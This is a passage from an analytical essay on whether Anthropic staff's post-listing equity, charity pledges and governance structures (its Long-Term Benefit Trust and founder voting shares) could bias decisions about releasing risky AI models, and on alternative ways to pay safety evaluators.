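On the other hand, the total leaves out shares that staff already own. The terms of the lock-up, which restricts sales after a listing, give a rough idea of how many there are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that up to 316 million shares could go on sale from the first day. They belong to current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders, and the limit is 10% of everything the group has under lock-up. If 316 million is exactly that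 10%, the group holds about 3.2 billion shares, options and RSUs. The mix would then be roughly 56% options, 32% RSUs and 11% shares, assuming that the lock-up covers every award. (Employees also receive a special class of share with limited votes, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives it no economic rights, so it is not a financial stake.)

Individual holdings also differ widely from the average. Cameron cites estimates that about 600 early employees hold more than $100m each and that up to 2,800 hold more than $10m. If so, about half the staff have less than $10m, far below the $44m average. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) gives a more cautious estimate of at least 400 early hires with $100m or more.

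Options make up more than half of these holdings, but they barely reward variance because their average strike price is $2.91, about 3.5% of the offer price. Options with strike prices so far below the share price behave much like shares. On the same assumptions as the earlier table, average options on $10m of Anthropic stock have a delta of about $100,000 and a vega of only about $250.

Some recent grants may have strike prices much higher than the average, but there can't be many. Because a strike price can't be negative, at most 7% of the options could have one above half the offer price, even if all the others had a strike price of zero. RSUs have no strike price at all. The typical Anthropic employee therefore has a very large stake in the company's success but gains hardly anything from variance itself.

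The seven founders have the largest stakes, worth about $19.9bn each at the offer price and more than $20bn after the first day of trading. They made nearly $2bn between them in the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). That averages about $280m each, or 1.4% of what they held. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each of them with about $4bn at the offer price. Until they sell or donate the pledged shares, the amount available for the causes they support depends on the share price.

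### What selling changes

Anthropic's other staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and Fore reports that they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. At the offer price, the shares they could sell on the first day were worth up to $26bn. Once the restrictions end, staff can sell vested shares on the exchange without waiting for Anthropic to arrange a buyer. Anthropic then can't threaten, as OpenAI did, to exclude former employees from tender offers, although it could still write other conditions into its equity grants.

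An employee who sells 45% of their shares cuts their delta by 45%, but may not become more careful. The earlier evaluator, with $10m in shares and $1m elsewhere, required about an 88.5% chance of success to approve the release. If they first sold 45% of their shares, they would have, ignoring tax, $5.5m in shares and $5.5m elsewhere. A disaster would then leave them with $5.5m instead of $1m, so they would approve the release at any chance above about 79%, even further below the 93.75% needed when harm to outsiders is counted. But the sale also cuts their gain from a successful release from $4m to $2.2m, so they would have less financial reason to ignore their conscience.

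## Do these stakes bias safety decisions?

In 2024, a researcher proposed that AI labs pay their risk evaluators in cash instead of equity. Evaluators who raise the alarm could lose a lot of money, because their equity would probably fall in value if the company stopped building and releasing models.

The argument applies to plain shares as much as to options, since a delayed release can lower the value of both.

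### Whether a warning should cost the speaker

One participant in the discussion that followed said the strongest objection they knew of was that a warning is more credible if it costs the speaker money. Evaluators who are paid like everyone else may also seem like ordinary colleagues, so the rest of the company may listen to them more readily than to people it sees as a rival safety camp.

Equity can make evaluators' warnings more reliable but also lead them to miss more dangerous models, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. Evaluators with cash salaries warn about 9 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones, so half their warnings are correct. Evaluators with equity need stronger evidence before they warn. They warn about 5 dangerous models and 1 safe one, so five-sixths of their warnings are correct, but they miss 5 dangerous models instead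 of 1. At an AI lab, those missed dangers could matter much more than the false alarms.

An evaluator's credibility also depends on the audience. Inside the company, an evaluator who recommends a delay can point out that it will hurt everyone's equity, including their own. Outsiders find it harder to tell what is in a lab's interest, and many already suspect that labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. They would probably find it easier to trust an evaluator with no stake in the lab.

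Another participant replied that neither loyalty nor personal cost should matter, because a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk. The person who raised the objection agreed, but doubted that labs worked that way and still thought labs should pay evaluators in cash.

### Two Anthropic employees on their own equity

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He called the conflict of interest from equity real. Equity could distort someone's view of the risk, or lead someone who saw the risk clearly to choose what was best for shareholders. He thought this was especially true of leaders, who have the most equity and influence. Refusing equity would do much to solve the problem, though people may also keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

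He planned to accept the equity anyway and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He could donate some of the money, and he valued security, freedom in his later career and being able to help his family. He was unsure whether refusing equity would make a good general rule. If safety staff gave up their equity without compensation, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable, and strong researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities work instead. Replacing the equity with the same amount of cash would avoid this pay gap.

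These are reasonable grounds for taking the money. They don't show that his judgement will be unaffected, and he didn't claim that they did.

Another Anthropic employee went further and said that equity hardly affected their decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and expected to donate most of the rest. When they argued inside the company for something commercially costly, they didn't notice their equity influencing them. If money drove their choices, they said, they would put much more effort into reducing their tax bill. They thought that their social circle and their stable, high-status job biased them far more. They said that even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect as equity on how a person thinks about AI.

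### Why people may not notice a bias

Experiments give good reason to distrust this kind of introspection. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked people to value a company while playing the buyer, the seller or an auditor for one side. People on the seller's side gave higher values, even in private estimates, where accuracy earned them more money. They had no reason to exaggerate in private, as they might when bargaining, so they apparently believed their own biased figures.

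Bias also depends on when people learn which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the details of a lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to predict the judge's award and negotiate a settlement. When participants knew their roles before they read the case, 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterward, only 6% failed, and their predictions were closer together. Having a side seems to affect how people read the evidence. Lab evaluators usually have their equity before they see any test results, so a resolution to be fair at the end may come too late.

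Both experiments used small payments and simple tasks, so we can't infer from them how far $10m would shift an expert's view of a dangerous model. They also don't isolate the effect of money. Moore and colleagues found that affiliation with an interested party biased people's judgement, which supports the employee's view that social ties matter a great deal. The point about tax is weaker, because a person can neglect their tax return and still read an ambiguous test result too favourably.

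Social pressure and equity are hard to separate, because even an evaluator paid only in cash would work among thousands of people at Anthropic whose wealth depends on the company. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites five people, three of them former employees, who said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

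### What a charity pledge changes

A pledge limits how much donors can spend on themselves, but donors who care about their chosen charity's work still want the share price to rise because the charity would receive more money. The Anthropic employee accepted this, but argued that giving up their own equity would make little difference because colleagues planned to support similar causes with vastly more money. The employee estimated that 99% of their altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed would remain.

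The sums involved make bias plausible. The founders' pledges cover about $111bn of stock at the offer price. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, worth another $70bn, into its own Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). People who care about the causes this money might support have a reason to want a high share price even if they own no shares, and paying them in cash instead of stock would not remove that reason.

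A pledge could even make a donor more willing to take risks. The cautious evaluator in the earlier example required about an 88.5% chance of success. If they had pledged all their shares and valued every donated dollar equally, they would care only about the average outcome and accept about a 71% chance. Full concern for outsiders would raise the threshold to 93.75%, but pledging shares doesn't create that concern.

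### What staff and companies have done

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors led by Thrive Capital were then preparing to buy employees' stakes at a company valuation of about $86bn, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

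The staff had an obvious financial reason to want Altman back, but many were also loyal to him or thought that the board had endangered the company's mission without explaining itself. Some presumably signed the letter because everyone around them had. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too, although his equity had been just as much at risk when he voted. Microsoft had offered to match the pay of anyone who joined it, so it is unclear how much staff expected to lose by leaving.

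Outside investigators later concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because it was worried about AI safety, and the revolt was not a judgement about whether a model was safe. The episode does show that a united staff, backed by investors, could reverse a decision that the board had the legal power to make.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview might be evidence against bias. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found that the practical gain in finding those flaws was unclear.

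The restriction may also have been good for shareholders. A wave of attacks using Claude could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and saying publicly that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising for it. The delay was also short, as Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. People with a large stake in Anthropic could have favoured this policy for the same reasons as people with none, or for purely commercial reasons.

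Belief in a lab's mission can bias safety decisions too. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Someone who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead has a reason to approve a release even if they own no shares.

Some staff object even at a cost to themselves. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day of its listing. But each such resignation leaves the remaining staff, on average, slightly more favourable to the company's plans.

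### Who could overrule the staff

Anthropic has given some control to trustees with no money at stake. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats and can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors through a single Class T share, which carries no economic rights.

The trustees don't decide on releases themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the listing documents deny them any authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they choose. It is also unclear whether a difficult release must go to the board. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for this. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board does have a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026.

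The seven founders jointly hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and lets them elect the other three directors. It has no economic rights, so they can give away most of their stock without losing these votes. Other employees' special shares, which Anthropic calls Class E, carry only limited votes.

The trust is the one body whose members have no personal stake in a release, but the people with the largest stakes could remove it. NPR reports that dissolving it requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust's control in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for more tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that founders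 and employees could together overrule the trust.

Terminating the trust arrangement would not be easy, since a single founder could prevent it. Investors had more power under the earlier terms, when a supermajority of them could terminate it, according to a Harvard paper cited by Fortune (2026) before the listing. But the trustees might give way without a vote if they expected to lose one.

Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's safety committee has the more direct power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its chair does not sit on the company's board. But the nonprofit owns 26% of the company, so the money for its charitable work depends on OpenAI's value, much as it would with a pledge.

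Anthropic answers this concern by pointing to its founders, whom it calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He added that a stronger financial position only strengthened its resolve. A richer company can afford a longer delay, but that doesn't reduce what its staff would personally lose from one.

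### How else labs could pay for safety judgements

Cash pay would remove an evaluator's direct stake in the share price, and labs can afford it. Participants in the 2024 discussion put a mid-level engineer's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators with cash would cost about $30m a year, compared with the $81.3bn Anthropic raised in its listing. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. A researcher who moved into the role would still hold old equity, and giving up future gains might put good people off.

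Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't change the incentives of the people who act on their advice. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model, but the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether it is safe enough to release. Less biased evidence would help, but an executive with a large stake could still discount it.

One participant suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved a warning right, and then giving them a huge prize. This would exclude people who need an income. It would also fail to reward the most useful warnings, because if a lab cancels a release in response to a warning, nobody may ever learn whether the model was dangerous.

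Longer vesting is meant to stop people from profiting from a release by selling their shares before its harm appears. Kubick, Robinson and Starks (2025), summarised in Texas A&M University's *Balancing Act*, studied more than 16,000 firm-years from 1998 to 2020. Boards chose longer vesting periods for new grants when a chief executive already had a high vega, especially if the company faced a risk of extreme losses. When regulatory risk fell in certain industries after the 2016 US election, boards shortened the periods. Boards therefore appear to use vesting to restrain risk-taking, but the study doesn't establish that it works.

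Longer vesting could make safety decisions at an AI lab more biased, because an evaluator whose grant vests over eight years instead of four has more to lose by resigning in protest or getting fired. A lab could instead let equity vest on the usual schedule but require staff to keep the shares for some years, even after they leave. Staff would then still own the shares if harm came to light, but they would forfeit no more by leaving than they do now.

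Debt-like pay, such as a fixed sum due in ten years if the company can still pay its debts, removes the reward for variance. An evaluator who was owed $10m this way, instead of holding shares, would gain nothing from a successful release and could lose the $10m if the company failed. But Anthropic's staff already get little reward for variance, and a company worth more than $1tn could do enormous harm and still pay them. Debt-like pay might even turn staff against a long pause. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, and a company with bills of that size might struggle to survive without new products.

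A clawback based on outcomes could take into account injuries to outsiders as well as losses to the company. But it could take back only what a person received, so their loss would still be capped. Establishing that a model caused the harm might take years, and anyone who faced repaying millions would have a reason to hide the early signs. After the 2024 dispute over exit agreements, staff would also have good reason to want someone other than their employer to decide who must repay.

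The most ambitious suggestion was equity that pays out only if AI safely makes the world much better. This would give staff a financial reason to support a pause or a more careful rival, provided it paid out whichever company succeeded. If it paid only when their own company built that AI, they would still want to build it first. Someone would also have to define a good outcome in advance and decide, perhaps decades later, whether it had happened. Staff would need other income until then, and all the holders would want the outcome to be judged good.
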